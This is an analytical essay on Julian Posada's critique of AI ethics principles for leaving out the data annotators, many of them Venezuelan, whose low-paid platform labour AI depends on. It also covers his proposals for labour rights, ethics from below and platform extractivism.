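# Julian Posada's critique of AI ethics principles and his case for ethics from below

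## Data workers and the AI ethics principles of the late 2010s

Julian Posada is a sociologist and information scientist at Yale University who studies the people who produce the data that artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from. Most of the workers he has interviewed live in Venezuela, where they label images and text on home computers. He also criticizes AI ethics principles, the published statements of values, such as fairness and transparency, that companies, governments and research institutions say should guide AI. He argues that these statements leave out the workers the technology depends on. The principles multiplied after 2016 in response to public worry about what AI would do, while data work grew because carmakers and technology firms suddenly needed millions of labelled pictures.

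### One annotation task, from requester to worker and back

A program that recognises pedestrians learns from photographs in which a person has already marked the pedestrians. Engineers treat those marks as the correct answers, or ground truth, when they train and test the program. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, use the term data work for the labour of collecting, curating, classifying, labelling and verifying such data. The most common kind is data annotation, which means attaching labels to images, text, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. The tasks they found varied widely. One offered $2.50 for a photograph of the worker's glasses prescription, another had workers choose the better of two lists of search suggestions, and a third had them act as a social media company's automated assistant.

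Firms that need such data mostly buy it from outside suppliers. Some hire outsourcing companies, which employ annotators on their own premises. Others use labour platforms, websites that split the work into small tasks, offer them to people they class as freelancers and manage those people largely through software. In the University of California Press's *Q&A with Julián Posada, Author of "Platform Extractivism"* (2026), Posada compares this arrangement to an "Uber" for data production.

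To train a self-driving car, a company may want every pixel in a frame from a traffic video assigned to an object. Labelling one such image can take a person up to two hours, according to Schmidt (2019) in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, a study for the German trade unions' Hans-Böckler foundation. The requester, the company that orders and pays for the labels, decides which objects count and writes the instructions, including the rules for doubtful cases. In the instructions for one road-labelling task that Miceli and Posada read, the ordinary pedestrian label covered people sitting on the ground or on a bench. Whoever wrote the first version had not considered people who sleep in the street, and an update later added a separate label for people lying down.

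How much the requester does after that depends on the platform. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and takes tasks of any kind, the requester does nearly everything. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds against misinformation, the requester creates the task, sets its general criteria and uploads a file to recruit a batch of workers. On Toloka, a similar platform, the requester pastes the instructions into a box and chooses an audience and a reward. Schmidt adds that on Mechanical Turk the requester also trains the workers, checks their results and controls their pay, while Amazon prefers not to take responsibility for the quality of the labels or the working conditions.

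That system could not deliver the precision carmakers wanted, so specialist platforms such as Hive and Scale AI emerged to serve them. Scale AI's workers log in to a separate site called Remotasks. These companies promise clients more than 99 per cent accuracy. To achieve it, they select and train the workers, build the annotation tools, check the labels in several layers and pay the workers themselves. Schmidt thought this was somewhat better for the workers, who no longer had to deal with many different clients and could count on the operator for payment. He also saw that it put their status as independent contractors in doubt, since a company that selects, trains, supervises and pays people looks much like their employer.

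*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a Venezuelan couple, María and Rogelio, who emigrated to Colombia with their two children, lost their livelihoods there during the pandemic and returned home. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive and earned 18 cents labelling cars, signs, buildings and roads in photographs, using an old computer that the government had once given out to schoolchildren. Rogelio earned just over two dollars on his first day and moved the money to PayPal to check that it was real.

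These workers see a picture, instructions that are often in English, and a menu of labels that they usually cannot extend. Many run the instructions through Google Translate or rely on Spanish guides that other workers have written. The requester's name is often missing. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a broadcast interview with Posada, reports that most workers did not know whom they were working for or what the work was for. Schmidt interviewed the heads of six platforms but could not confirm any carmaker as a client, because the platforms had signed non-disclosure agreements.

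In outsourcing companies, managers and reviewers judge the labels workers submit, while on labour platforms software does most of this. The standard is the requester's own idea of the right answer. Instructions warned that people who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid", and one document said workers would earn nothing for a scene with faulty laser-scanner data, which they were supposed to spot before they began. Rodolfo, one of the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed, complained that his platform expelled people who had followed the instructions thoroughly. Platform workers could not send feedback to requesters, so they had no way to dispute what a picture showed with the people who had defined the labels.

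The platforms in Miceli and Posada's study paid workers for accepted tasks only once their earnings reached a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars. Workers who fell short had to wait another week, and those whom the platform banned before they reached the minimum lost their balance, a practice the two researchers call institutionalised wage theft. María and Rogelio's family earned 20 dollars in a single day in December 2020 from a task called "Beast Mode", which involved labelling objects in apartments. Within months, the rates had dropped so far that their work on Hive no longer reached the weekly minimum of 5 dollars.

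People put up with these terms because the alternatives were worse. Miceli and Posada report that Venezuelan workers earned 15 to 60 dollars a week, about 20 on average, when the national minimum wage was around one dollar a month. Data work was the main source of income for three quarters of Venezuelan data workers, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which compares Venezuela with Argentina and Brazil. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that some began very early in the morning to match the business hours of clients in the United States and Europe, and that online groups of workers provided the support and training an employer normally would. *Where does AI come from* (2025) describes how the work can also pass through layers of contractors and brokers, which in Venezuela handle payments.

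All of this also happens in rich countries and in work that doesn't involve pictures of roads. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who was about to start a doctorate in literature when he saw an advertisement for training language models in December 2024. The advertisement was from Outlier, which Scale AI owns.

### The wave of principles

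Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalls in the Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set of AI principles seemed to arrive every other day. She collected them and recognised a recurring vocabulary, but could not tell how far the documents agreed. The resulting study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values.

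Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched more widely for their survey, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. By April 2019 they had found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Private companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and SAP, had issued 19, and government agencies 18. Most of the others came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profit organisations and professional associations. Only one came from a federation of trade unions, UNI Global Union.

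No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The documents agreed less on what these principles meant. Transparency could mean publishing source code, explaining a decision in non-technical terms, or disclosing who answers for a system. "Responsible AI" was a common phrase, but the documents rarely defined responsibility, and they assigned it to very different actors, from designers to whole industries. The documents were soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, and 24 of them addressed only people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its employees.

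The issuers clustered in rich countries. The United States accounted for 20 documents and the United Kingdom for 14, together more than a third of the total. South America, where Hive and Remotasks found many of their annotators, and Africa were represented in this collection, the larger of the two surveys, only through international organisations. No country on either continent had a document of its own. Jobin and colleagues concede that their search may have favoured English. Ienca and Vayena also describe the global south as underrepresented in a report for the Council of Europe (2020), but they worked on the survey with Jobin, so the report is hardly independent evidence. Some Latin American governments did have plans for AI. Posada (2020), in *The Future of Work is Here*, counts them among the governments behind 28 national AI strategies.

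The documents did discuss work, and public-sector issuers in particular worried about the labour market. Solidarity, which appeared in 6 of the 84, mostly concerned the effects of AI on jobs. The documents called for a strong social safety net and for sharing the gains. In passages like these, the worker is someone whose existing job AI may change or eliminate.

### Deployment and development

Annotators have a different relation to the technology, which Posada describes in his 2020 commentary by distinguishing deployment from development. He uses "deployment" for every application of AI to human labour and "development" for creating, sustaining and maintaining AI systems, which also takes labour.

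Posada's examples of deployment are familiar. Hiring software that selects people similar to past hires can exclude qualified minority applicants. Productivity apps and workplace wellness programmes continuously give employers data about their staff. Automation is the most discussed example, though Posada agrees with researchers who expect machines to take over particular tasks more often than whole jobs. He thinks the present danger is that the remaining jobs get worse, requiring less skill and involving more surveillance.

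Posada draws on *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018) to discuss development. In it, Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler traced Amazon's voice assistant from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. They found engineers and technicians, but also people paid little per task, or nothing, to supervise the system, correct it and sometimes impersonate it.

The distinction is between kinds of labour, and one person can do both at once. A Venezuelan annotator helps develop one AI system while other software assigns the tasks, scores the answers and may close the account. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes drivers in the United States who deliver for Amazon under cameras that can penalise them even for yawning. The recordings are used to improve the same cameras, though the drivers' job descriptions do not call them AI trainers. So a rule against unexplained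 decisions by workplace software could also protect an annotator, if it covered freelancers. But a rule about bias in hiring software, or a retraining scheme for people whose jobs disappear, would not change piece rates or payout minimums.

### Posada's route to the subject

Posada grew up in Cali, Colombia. He traces many of his ideas about workers' struggles to his father, a factory worker and member of a cooperative. At 18, he moved to France to study. Posada recounts what happened next in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), a podcast interview of 22 November. An internship in the gaming division of a French company led to a master's thesis about a streamer who broadcast National Assembly debates on Twitch, a site mostly for video games. The French National Centre for Scientific Research then recruited him for a project on how delivery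 apps were changing restaurateurs' work.

Posada was planning a doctorate on the gig economy when AI principles became a popular topic around 2018. He told Hendrix that, as a labour scholar, he was "very upset" to find that they rarely mentioned work. When they did, it was always the future of work. Yet Antonio Casilli, Mary L. Gray and Lilly Irani had already described people who worked for AI on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, and Posada found these workers' perspectives nowhere in the documents. He was recalling this eight years later, when he had a new book on the subject, but he made the same complaint in print in 2020, and Jobin and colleagues' findings on solidarity are consistent with it.

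Posada pursued the question in a doctorate in information science at the University of Toronto. At first he had no particular country in mind. Research on online freelancing had pointed to places like India and the Philippines. Then, at a conference in Paris in 2019, Schmidt presented figures from Alexa, a web-traffic service, showing heavy traffic to data-work platforms from Venezuela. Schmidt wrote in a report that year that hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans had joined in 2018 and that they made up 75 per cent of the workforce on some new platforms. Hardly anyone was studying data workers in Latin America, and Posada spoke Spanish.

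These numbers are rough. Posada told the University of California Press that nobody knows who the workers are, not even the platforms, because whole families share one account and some individuals hold several. He is more definite about why so many of the workers are Venezuelan. The highest inflation in the world pushed people to look for income in foreign currency, an earlier period of high oil revenue had left the country with the necessary infrastructure, and close-knit communities gave the support that neither the state nor the platforms provided. Demand for labelled data surged just as the economy collapsed, which Schmidt, in an article on the Pulitzer Center's site, likened to "a freak coincidence".

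The pandemic forced Posada to do his fieldwork online. His book based on it, *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026), draws on interviews with 38 data workers and analyses of web traffic and annotation instructions. For the study with Miceli, he recruited Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups and then through respondents' acquaintances, so people without such connections are missing. The study is therefore good evidence of how the work is done, but not of how many people do it.

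Posada held visiting posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Weizenbaum Institute (Data & Society, 2025), then went to Yale as a postdoctoral associate and became assistant professor of American Studies there. Just Tech, the fellowship programme that supported the book, describes his project in its profile *Julian Posada* as a study of human rights and dignity in the development of AI, at a time when public discussion is mostly about deployment.

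## Posada's argument, from labour rights to ethics from below

*The Future of Work Is Here*, the commentary in which Posada separated deployment from development, appeared in July 2020 in the *C4eJournal*, a Toronto ethics journal. It contains no interviews and relies on other people's documents and studies. The workers' own accounts appeared a year later in an essay.

### Existing rights at work as a better basis

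In the commentary, Posada calls ethics a cornerstone and asks for principles that are "more comprehensive". He worries that the existing principles have no means of enforcement, so a company can publish a commitment to fairness, ignore it and lose nothing except perhaps some reputation. He also cites a warning by the researchers Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna that corporations have immense influence over how principles develop. He would rather see governments, industry and non-governmental organisations govern AI together, provided that governments do not hand their responsibilities to industry.

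Posada also objects to the gaps in representation that Jobin and colleagues found, but his most distinctive complaint concerns labour. He writes that although the principles reflect concern about the future of jobs, none covers the labour needed to develop and maintain AI. He gives no count to support this sweeping claim about dozens of documents. Following Valerio De Stefano, who writes on the regulation of work, he adds that the documents treat labour only as a quantity, addressing the number of future jobs but not their quality.

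Labour platforms are his test case. He concedes that they employ a small part of the world's workforce, but AI development and deployment happen together on them. He finds that the platforms fail the documents' own standards of privacy, accountability, explainability and fairness. The software records what workers do and directs them without any explanation for its decisions. Platforms also make it hard for workers to act together, sometimes deliberately.

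Posada proposes to start from existing human rights conventions rather than draft better principles. In 1998 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, listed a set of fundamental rights. Posada summarises them as freedom of association and collective bargaining, the elimination of forced labour, the abolition of child labour and of discrimination, and equal remuneration. He thinks these rights meet workers' concerns better than any of the recent AI documents. A ban on child labour might cover a 13-year-old who labels cars on Hive, as María and Rogelio's son did, whereas a transparency principle does not. Freedom of association is directly relevant to platforms that obstruct organising. De Stefano also prefers human rights because they limit what managers, whether people or programs, may do to people's autonomy and dignity.

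Rights are hard to uphold in data work because the worker, the platform and the requester may each be in a different country, under different laws, while most regulation of AI applies only within national borders. Posada therefore turns to "regulatory markets", an idea that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield published in 2019. Governments would decide on the principles and outcomes they want, and private regulators working internationally would check that companies comply. Posada suggests calling them "independent regulators" instead.

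The closest working example Posada found was Fairwork, a foundation that scores digital labour platforms on five principles: fair pay, fair conditions, fair contracts, fair management and fair representation. Its model is the Fair Trade movement. It publishes the scores to show workers, clients and the public how a platform treats people, hoping that this openness will improve conditions.

Posada says Fairwork "operates similarly" to Clark and Hadfield's regulators, but the two are only loosely similar. Those regulators would oversee compliance on behalf of governments, while Fairwork can only embarrass a platform, which is free to carry on as before. This weakness is close to the one he criticises in AI principles. He is better read as proposing a combination, since he says that ratings and independent regulators should complement government regulation and workers' collective action. On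 this reading, ILO rights would set the standards, governments would enforce them, and bodies like Fairwork would provide information.

Posada ends the commentary by writing that the issue is "who will own the machines" and have a say in how people and machines relate, rather than whether machines will replace people. But nothing he proposes would change who owns them. Collective bargaining could give workers some say over their conditions, though not obviously over what an AI system is for.

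### Melba, Juan and Roberto

*Why AI Needs Ethics from Below* (Posada, 2021) is mainly about having a say. The essay also circulates as "A New AI Lexicon: Labor", which has caused some confusion, but both titles refer to the same text. Its catalogue entry, in *New AI lexicon*, gives both titles and the date 23 September 2021. The AI Now Institute, the research organisation that published the essay, lists the same date. The essay was part of a series for which the institute had invited alternatives to the usual ways of talking about AI, and other entries covered consent, human rights and existential risk.

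Melba, a pensioner in Venezuela whom Posada interviewed, got up at four every morning to annotate data. Working full time, she could earn 15 to 20 dollars a week. Posada does not give her hours, but if she worked 40 a week, that comes to between 37.5 and 50 cents an hour. Democracy Now! later reported pay of "as little as 50 cents per hour", which is the top of that range, so either Melba worked less than 40 hours or some people earned less than the reported figure. Her pension was worth about a dollar a month, which she said was "not enough to buy half a dozen eggs". Four weeks of annotation could earn her 60 to 80 times as much.

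Juan started because a close relative recommended the work, and he liked working at home, at his own pace, next to his family. His tasks took anything from a single click to several hours. At first he made less than 10 dollars a week. As he became faster and more accurate, his earnings rose to 40 dollars, and once to 70. Then the platform banned him and refused to pay him for two weeks of work. He never learned why, and he had nobody to appeal to.

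The platform's facial recognition system could not verify the identity of Roberto, who is Black. When he asked for help on Discord, the chat service where managers and workers were supposed to communicate, the moderators removed him from the server. "I was expelled for asking a question!" he told Posada. The story doesn't establish why the software failed to recognise him, but it shows a worker in the AI industry shut out first by an AI system and then by the people who could have corrected it.

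Roberto was more troubled by a task that involved marking objects in pictures of house interiors, apparently taken from floor level as something moved from room to room. Some showed people undressed or changing their clothes. He suspected that the owners had not consented, but he kept quiet about this too, because he thought any question could get him expelled. The task resembles María and Rogelio's "Beast Mode", which also used footage from a camera near the ground, but the essay doesn't name the platform, so these may be different tasks.

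Other workers discussed these pictures on a platform forum. One was frightened to think where they came from. Another did not know what the task was for and thought it might be nice to know. Someone supposed they were teaching a robot, and joked that if robots ever dominated the world, "that's on us". Another worker guessed that the residents knew the robot could take pictures but not that humans were looking at them, since this was probably disclosed somewhere in terms and conditions that nobody reads. A moderator then told everyone that this was a project, that they should not make it public, and that they could read the platform's rules.

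The silence was sometimes official policy. A post introducing workers to a major technology company's project included the question of what to do if a task asked for something illegal, and the answer began, "Drop your morals at the door." It told workers to expect pornography and file sharing and to annotate them like anything else. Anyone who was truly uncomfortable could release the task, which spared that worker but did not bring the objection to anyone who could act on it.

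### The argument in steps

The essay is short and moves quickly between stories and conclusions. Set out in order, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems depend on the labour of outsourced data workers.
2. The platforms that organise this labour deny workers basic rights. They ban people without giving a reason and keep wages those people have already earned.
3. The platforms also stop workers from questioning the data they handle or discussing its uses.
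4. An AI system is not ethical if making it depends on violating the rights of the people who make it.
5. Data workers notice things about the data and its uses that designers miss, and nobody can properly judge whether AI benefits humanity without that knowledge.
6. The existing AI ethics principles, which come mainly from the global north, neither secure these workers' rights nor give them a hearing.

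Posada concludes that following the existing principles is not enough to make AI fair, transparent or responsible. He argues that an ethics of AI has to start from the rights and views of marginalised people, including outsourced workers.

Two separate arguments support the conclusion that the principles are not enough, one about rights and the other about knowledge, and either is sufficient if it works. The case for ethics from below needs more support. The premises justify *including* data workers in decisions about AI, but *starting* from them also requires a reason to give their views priority over those of, say, patients whom a diagnostic system will examine. Posada's own wording varies. He criticises looking "from above", but in practice he asks to "incorporate" workers' voices, which is the weaker demand and the easier one to defend.

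He then attaches a condition to each of three terms that the AI ethics principles often use. AI cannot be fair unless platforms respect fair work principles. Transparency is impossible while platforms exclude and silence hundreds of workers. And AI cannot be responsible without care for the livelihoods of the people in developing countries who make it possible.

These are necessary conditions, not complete definitions. A company could pay its annotators well and still sell a face recognition system that fails on Black faces, and nothing in the essay suggests that Posada would call such a system fair. Fairness in AI usually concerns how a system treats the people it makes decisions about, and Posada extends it to how the people who trained the system are treated. His version of transparency requires that people inside the supply chain be able to find out what they are working on and talk about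 it, instead of requiring a company to disclose information to the public. By that standard, the moderator who closed the forum discussion violated transparency, even if the requester published many documents about its model.

The essay also briefly discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Posada writes that people constantly ask how to "align" AI and how to take account of the planet's many perspectives. He calls these questions essential but thinks nobody can answer them while designing systems that disregard outsourced workers' rights and voices. Annotators are among the people who bring values into a model. Posada later told the University of California Press that many of those he interviewed had trained content moderation systems, teaching them what clients consider "hate speech" or "adult content". The workers used their judgement to apply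 the clients' values. Posada's point is that a system can follow its clients' values faithfully even if nobody asked the people who labelled the data about theirs. He doesn't say what should happen when workers disagree with one another, as they presumably do about hate speech.

### A moral claim and a factual one

The essay tends to conflate the claim that a system built on exploitation is not ethical with the claim that excluded workers know things that designers miss. These claims need different kinds of support.

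The moral claim depends first on the treatment being exploitation. Melba earned many times her pension and Juan valued working at home, so someone could reply that the platforms offered them a better deal than anyone else did. That reply has some force against a complaint about low pay alone. It has much less against the platform that kept two weeks of Juan's wages, because offering a good deal doesn't entitle anyone to break its terms. The bans and the unpaid work, more than the hourly rate, are therefore the essay's best evidence of exploitation.

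The moral claim also needs a link between how a thing is made and what the thing is. A shirt from a sweatshop may fit well, and a model may make equally accurate predictions for every group of users even if a platform cheated the people who annotated its data. An engineer who uses "fair" for a statistical property of a model's output can accept everything Posada reports and still call the model fair. The link is much easier to make for "responsible", because organisations can act responsibly or irresponsibly, including when they choose a supplier. So the moral claim works best as a judgement on the companies that order and sell AI. Applying it to the model itself requires people to accept a wider use of words like "fair".

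This argument does not depend on the workers being perceptive. The platform would owe Melba just as much if she had never noticed anything odd in a picture.

The factual claim does depend on it, and evidence could prove the claim wrong. For the claim to hold, workers must notice things that are true and important, the designers must not already know them, and hearing about them must be able to change the system. The forum discussion is good evidence that workers notice things. The guess that residents had agreed to a robot's camera but not to human viewers identifies a real and quite subtle problem with consent. But the company that collected the pictures may have already known what was in them. If it knew and had no reason to care, telling it would achieve little, and workers would need the power to refuse or publicise the task. Posada would presumably reply that he wants workers to have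 both a say and that power. Still, a few conversations among people he found through online groups cannot settle how often annotators see what designers overlook.

A company could also act on one of the two claims without the other. It could pay annotators for their observations, improve its data, and still ban them without explanation. Or it could give them contracts, sick pay and a union but never ask what they think of the pictures. Posada's ethics from below requires both rights and a voice, so neither company would satisfy it.

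### Platform extractivism

The commentary and the essay criticise the treatment of data workers but don't explain why platforms treat them this way, which Posada tries to do in his later work. In a keynote in New York on 6 May 2025, summarised by the research institute Data & Society (2025), he used three stories to describe the conditions that make generative AI possible. He presented the technology as extractivist, meaning that it takes from communities' knowledge and resources as well as from workers. "We all do data work when we interact with AI," he said. The line is a good way to interest an audience of AI users, but it stretches the term "data work". Someone chatting with a model has no wages for a platform to withhold, so an argument from labour rights does not obviously apply to them.

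The concept of extractivism comes from Latin American debates about mining, oil and land, where it means accumulating wealth and power by draining life and resources from poor peripheries to rich centres. Posada uses the term "platform extractivism" for the similar way platforms draw value from workers whom an economic crisis has made vulnerable. He accepts that data is an unusual resource, since it is an abstraction of reality and isn't found in the ground.

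He describes the mechanism in his part of a conference panel by Grohmann, Hidalgo Cordero and colleagues, *Digital Labor desde Latin America* (2025). A new platform needs many workers quickly, so it makes joining easy and pays generously, much as Uber did with its first drivers. Once it has enough workers, it cuts the bonuses to increase its profit. Most workers leave, but some can't because they are ill, look after someone at home, or lost their former jobs in the crisis, so the platform keeps a workforce that will accept the lower rate.

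Cecilia, a Venezuelan medical student, went through this with her family on a platform that Posada calls Tasksource. It offered hourly pay, which is unusual in this business, and bonuses for difficult tasks such as labelling 3D images. The family made up to 60 dollars a week. After Christmas the platform ended the hourly programme, saying that people had logged time they hadn't worked. Many workers replied that the platform had logged less time than they had. The platform also cut the bonuses, and the family's income fell below 50 dollars a week.

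Posada sees the same cycle across countries. Web traffic to 14 data-work platforms peaked in the Philippines in 2018 and in Venezuela in 2021, and later rose and fell in Kenya. All three had adequate internet infrastructure and an economic crisis. The traffic is suggestive but not decisive evidence for the mechanism. Posada gives 2017 to 2020 as the period of his traffic analysis, so the later peaks must come from other data. Traffic can also fall because workers' prospects improve. Venezuela's economy improved somewhat after 2021, helped by oil revenue, and Cecilia left when she found other opportunities. The interviews, in which people describe the pay cuts and their reasons for staying, support the theory better than the traffic does.

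The 2026 book, *Platform Extractivism*, develops this from a study of three platforms. Posada examines what is new about organising such work through platforms and what continues older inequalities. According to the University of California Press's summary, he traces the platforms to the "enduring social inequalities" and differences of power that colonialism left behind. The book retains the concerns of the 2021 essay, with one chapter on how platforms profit from dependence and another, "Whose Meaning?", on whose interpretation of the data prevails. Hendrix adds that gig-style terms of work are now spreading even to doctors and lawyers, which would make the Venezuelan annotators an early case of a much wider change.

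The theory of extractivism changes what better principles can be expected to achieve. In 2020 the absence of data workers looked like an omission that a more comprehensive document could repair. If the theory is right, platforms make money because these workers have few rights and few alternatives, so a company that committed to protecting them would also have to accept higher costs. Action by one country would not be enough either. The Pulitzer Center reported that some platforms were already looking beyond Venezuela for even cheaper labour, so a rule that raised pay there might send the tasks elsewhere. This makes the international instruments proposed in the 2020 commentary both more necessary and harder to obtain.

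Posada still seeks reform, however. Just Tech lists the book, a policy report and organising workshops with workers among the planned results of his fellowship. The book's penultimate chapter is about other ways to produce data.

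## Principles, company standards or enforceable rights

Others had complained before Posada that AI ethics principles have no force. By 2020, philosophers and lawyers had been arguing for two years about what could make such principles bind a company, mostly with the people on whom companies use AI in mind. Posada takes a side in that argument and asks what his position would do for the people who label the data.

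### The dispute over enforcement

Luciano Floridi and colleagues made the best-known case for principles in *AI4People* (2018). They took four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. They meant the principles to supplement the law, arguing that a company can obey the law and still do harm or miss a chance to do good, and that shared principles help it notice both.

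This defence is partly persuasive for data work, because little law covers it. AFP (2025), a news agency, reported that Kenya has no law regulating data annotation. A company that took justice seriously could raise its Kenyan annotators' pay without waiting for parliament.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt pointed out that medicine also relies on a few broad principles, but has other supports that AI development mostly lacks. Doctors share the aim of serving their patients' health. They have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and regulators and courts can end their careers. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with the public's, and they don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke.

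Others suspected that weak principles suited the companies. "Ethics washing" is the charge that an organisation advertises its ethics to avoid regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made this charge in 2019 after the group dropped the "red lines" he had helped draft, which were uses of AI that Europe would never permit. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, whose warning about corporate influence Posada cites, proposed a remedy in 2020. They would base AI governance on human rights, which treaties and courts already protect, and let independent bodies investigate and punish violations.

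Posada agrees with nearly all of this, and his own 2020 proposals also start from human rights. He disagrees about whom the binding rule must protect. Even under Metzinger's red lines, Hive could have kept paying the same piece rates. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine has a similar gap, since medical regulators protect patients but not the workers who make scalpels.

The gap exists in the European Union's AI Act, although the Act is binding law with heavy fines and so meets the complaint about enforcement. Its article on data for high-risk systems lists annotation and labelling among the operations that developers must manage properly. But the article is about data quality, so a developer could meet its requirements with labels from a worker whose platform never paid her.

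### How far the principles leave data workers out

Posada claimed in 2020 that none of the principles covered the labour needed to develop and maintain AI. Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of 22 guidelines, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), comes close to confirming this. Most of the guidelines discussed privacy, fairness and accountability, but only a couple raised what Hagendorff called hidden costs. That category included energy and raw materials as well as labelling, clickwork and content moderation, so even those few may not have discussed workers' rights.

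Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues read 200 documents for *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023) and made labour rights one of their 17 categories, though it was much less common than transparency or fairness. Unlike Posada, they defined it as preserving workers' rights when AI comes between employers and employees. They found that the documents often focused on unemployment, so the workers concerned are again those whose jobs AI may change.

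The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, are an awkward case for Posada. Governments adopted them in May 2019, a year before his commentary. They call on everyone involved in AI to respect "internationally recognised labour rights" throughout a system's life cycle, which the OECD defines to include collecting and processing data. Together, the principle and the definition cover an annotator in Caracas, though neither mentions such workers. The OECD's separate recommendation on work is about skills and a fair transition for people whose jobs are changing. The chapter on the economy and labour in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is likewise mostly about the labour market and retraining.

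OpenAI's 2018 charter focuses on spreading the benefits of advanced AI and avoiding a dangerous race to build it. Google's February 2025 principles include a general commitment to human rights. Neither document mentions the people who label the company's data. Anthropic does mention them, but in a technical document, the May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models. There it writes that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair compensation and safe workplace practices, wherever the workers are. It doesn't specify wages or name the platforms.

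"Rarely", the word Posada used when he told Hendrix the story in 2026, is therefore about right, and "none" was too strong. The labour rights that do appear are so general that an annotator would have trouble enforcing them against anyone.

### Voluntary standards for buying data work

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, published more specific guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy data work. It advises buyers to pay every worker above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, choose suitable workers, check the instructions, and set up a regular way for workers to communicate with them. The Partnership also published an account of how the AI laboratory DeepMind had applied the guidelines.

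These rules are sensible and address several of the problems Posada and Miceli documented. A pilot would show when a task the buyer priced at one hour takes two. A living wage is also a much better standard than Venezuela's almost worthless minimum wage. Voluntary standards have another advantage that Posada's critics could emphasize more. A buyer can apply them along its whole supply chain, in Venezuela as well as in Ohio, while each country's labour law mostly stops at the border.

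Company standards don't protect workers when a buyer ignores them. A worker who doesn't know who the buyer is can't complain that it broke its own rules, and even if she learns its identity, she has no claim against it. Outside ratings can help by making bad treatment public. Fairwork, the foundation that Posada praised in 2020, gave Remotasks one point out of ten in its 2023 ratings of online platforms. The score embarrassed Scale AI but did not oblige the company to change anything.

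Sama, an annotation company with sites in Kenya and Uganda, is a more favourable example. It invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023, and Fairwork (2025) returned for a follow-up assessment against its AI Principles, a set of minimum standards for companies in the AI supply chain. By asking for inspection twice, Sama did more than protect its reputation. Yet good conditions at a supplier last only as long as the client keeps paying for them, and no assessment of Sama could control its clients' decisions. In April 2026 Meta gave notice that it was ending a major contract in Nairobi, and Sama began to lay off 1,108 people, according to WHIO, an American broadcaster.

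### Data work as a welcome choice

Some philosophers and economists would object that all this attention could hurt the workers. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), Matt Zwolinski made the general argument that a worker's choice to accept a sweatshop job is strong evidence that she prefers it to her alternatives. Outsiders who make the job more expensive may remove her best option, and they override her judgement while claiming to respect her.

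Data work offers good evidence for this view. Venezuelan annotators earned many times what a pension or a minimum-wage job paid. In Nairobi, David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kara Wahnschaffe ran a randomised trial and found that young people who received Sama's training and a referral for a job there later earned more than a control group. María and Rogelio, the couple at the start of Posada's 2026 book, told him they were grateful for the income. María had trained as an administrative technician and Rogelio had taught computer science, so they could judge a job offer.

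But they told him in the same interview, in the summer of 2021, the situation had become unsustainable. By then the platforms had sharply cut the pay for tasks the family had taught themselves to do. The Pulitzer Center quotes Posada as saying the platforms "make the rules of the game". Zwolinski's argument concerns a worker who accepts known terms. It is harder to apply when a platform can change the terms every week and the worker has already spent months learning the tasks.

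A deal can also be someone's best available option and still be exploitative. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that both sides can freely agree to a deal and gain from it while one takes an unfair share because the other has no better option. Data work often fits this description. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, links the concentration of data workers in the global south to constrained labour markets and high youth unemployment. In *An AI job boom?* (August 2026), Yang reported on ten interviews so far with workers in China and Australia. Yang found that poor pay drove experienced annotators away, so companies had begun to recruit through local government schemes for disabled people, who were less likely to quit because the job was often their last resort. Ten interviews cannot show how common this practice is, but if it is common, some companies seek out people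 with few alternatives, as Posada's theory of platform extractivism predicts.

The rate a platform advertises also overstates what people earn. In *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024), Posada traced what happened to workers' pay after it left the platforms. Venezuelan workers received dollars in online wallets and then had to find a way to convert the balance into money they could spend, often with help from people they trusted. No platform paid them for the time and effort this took.

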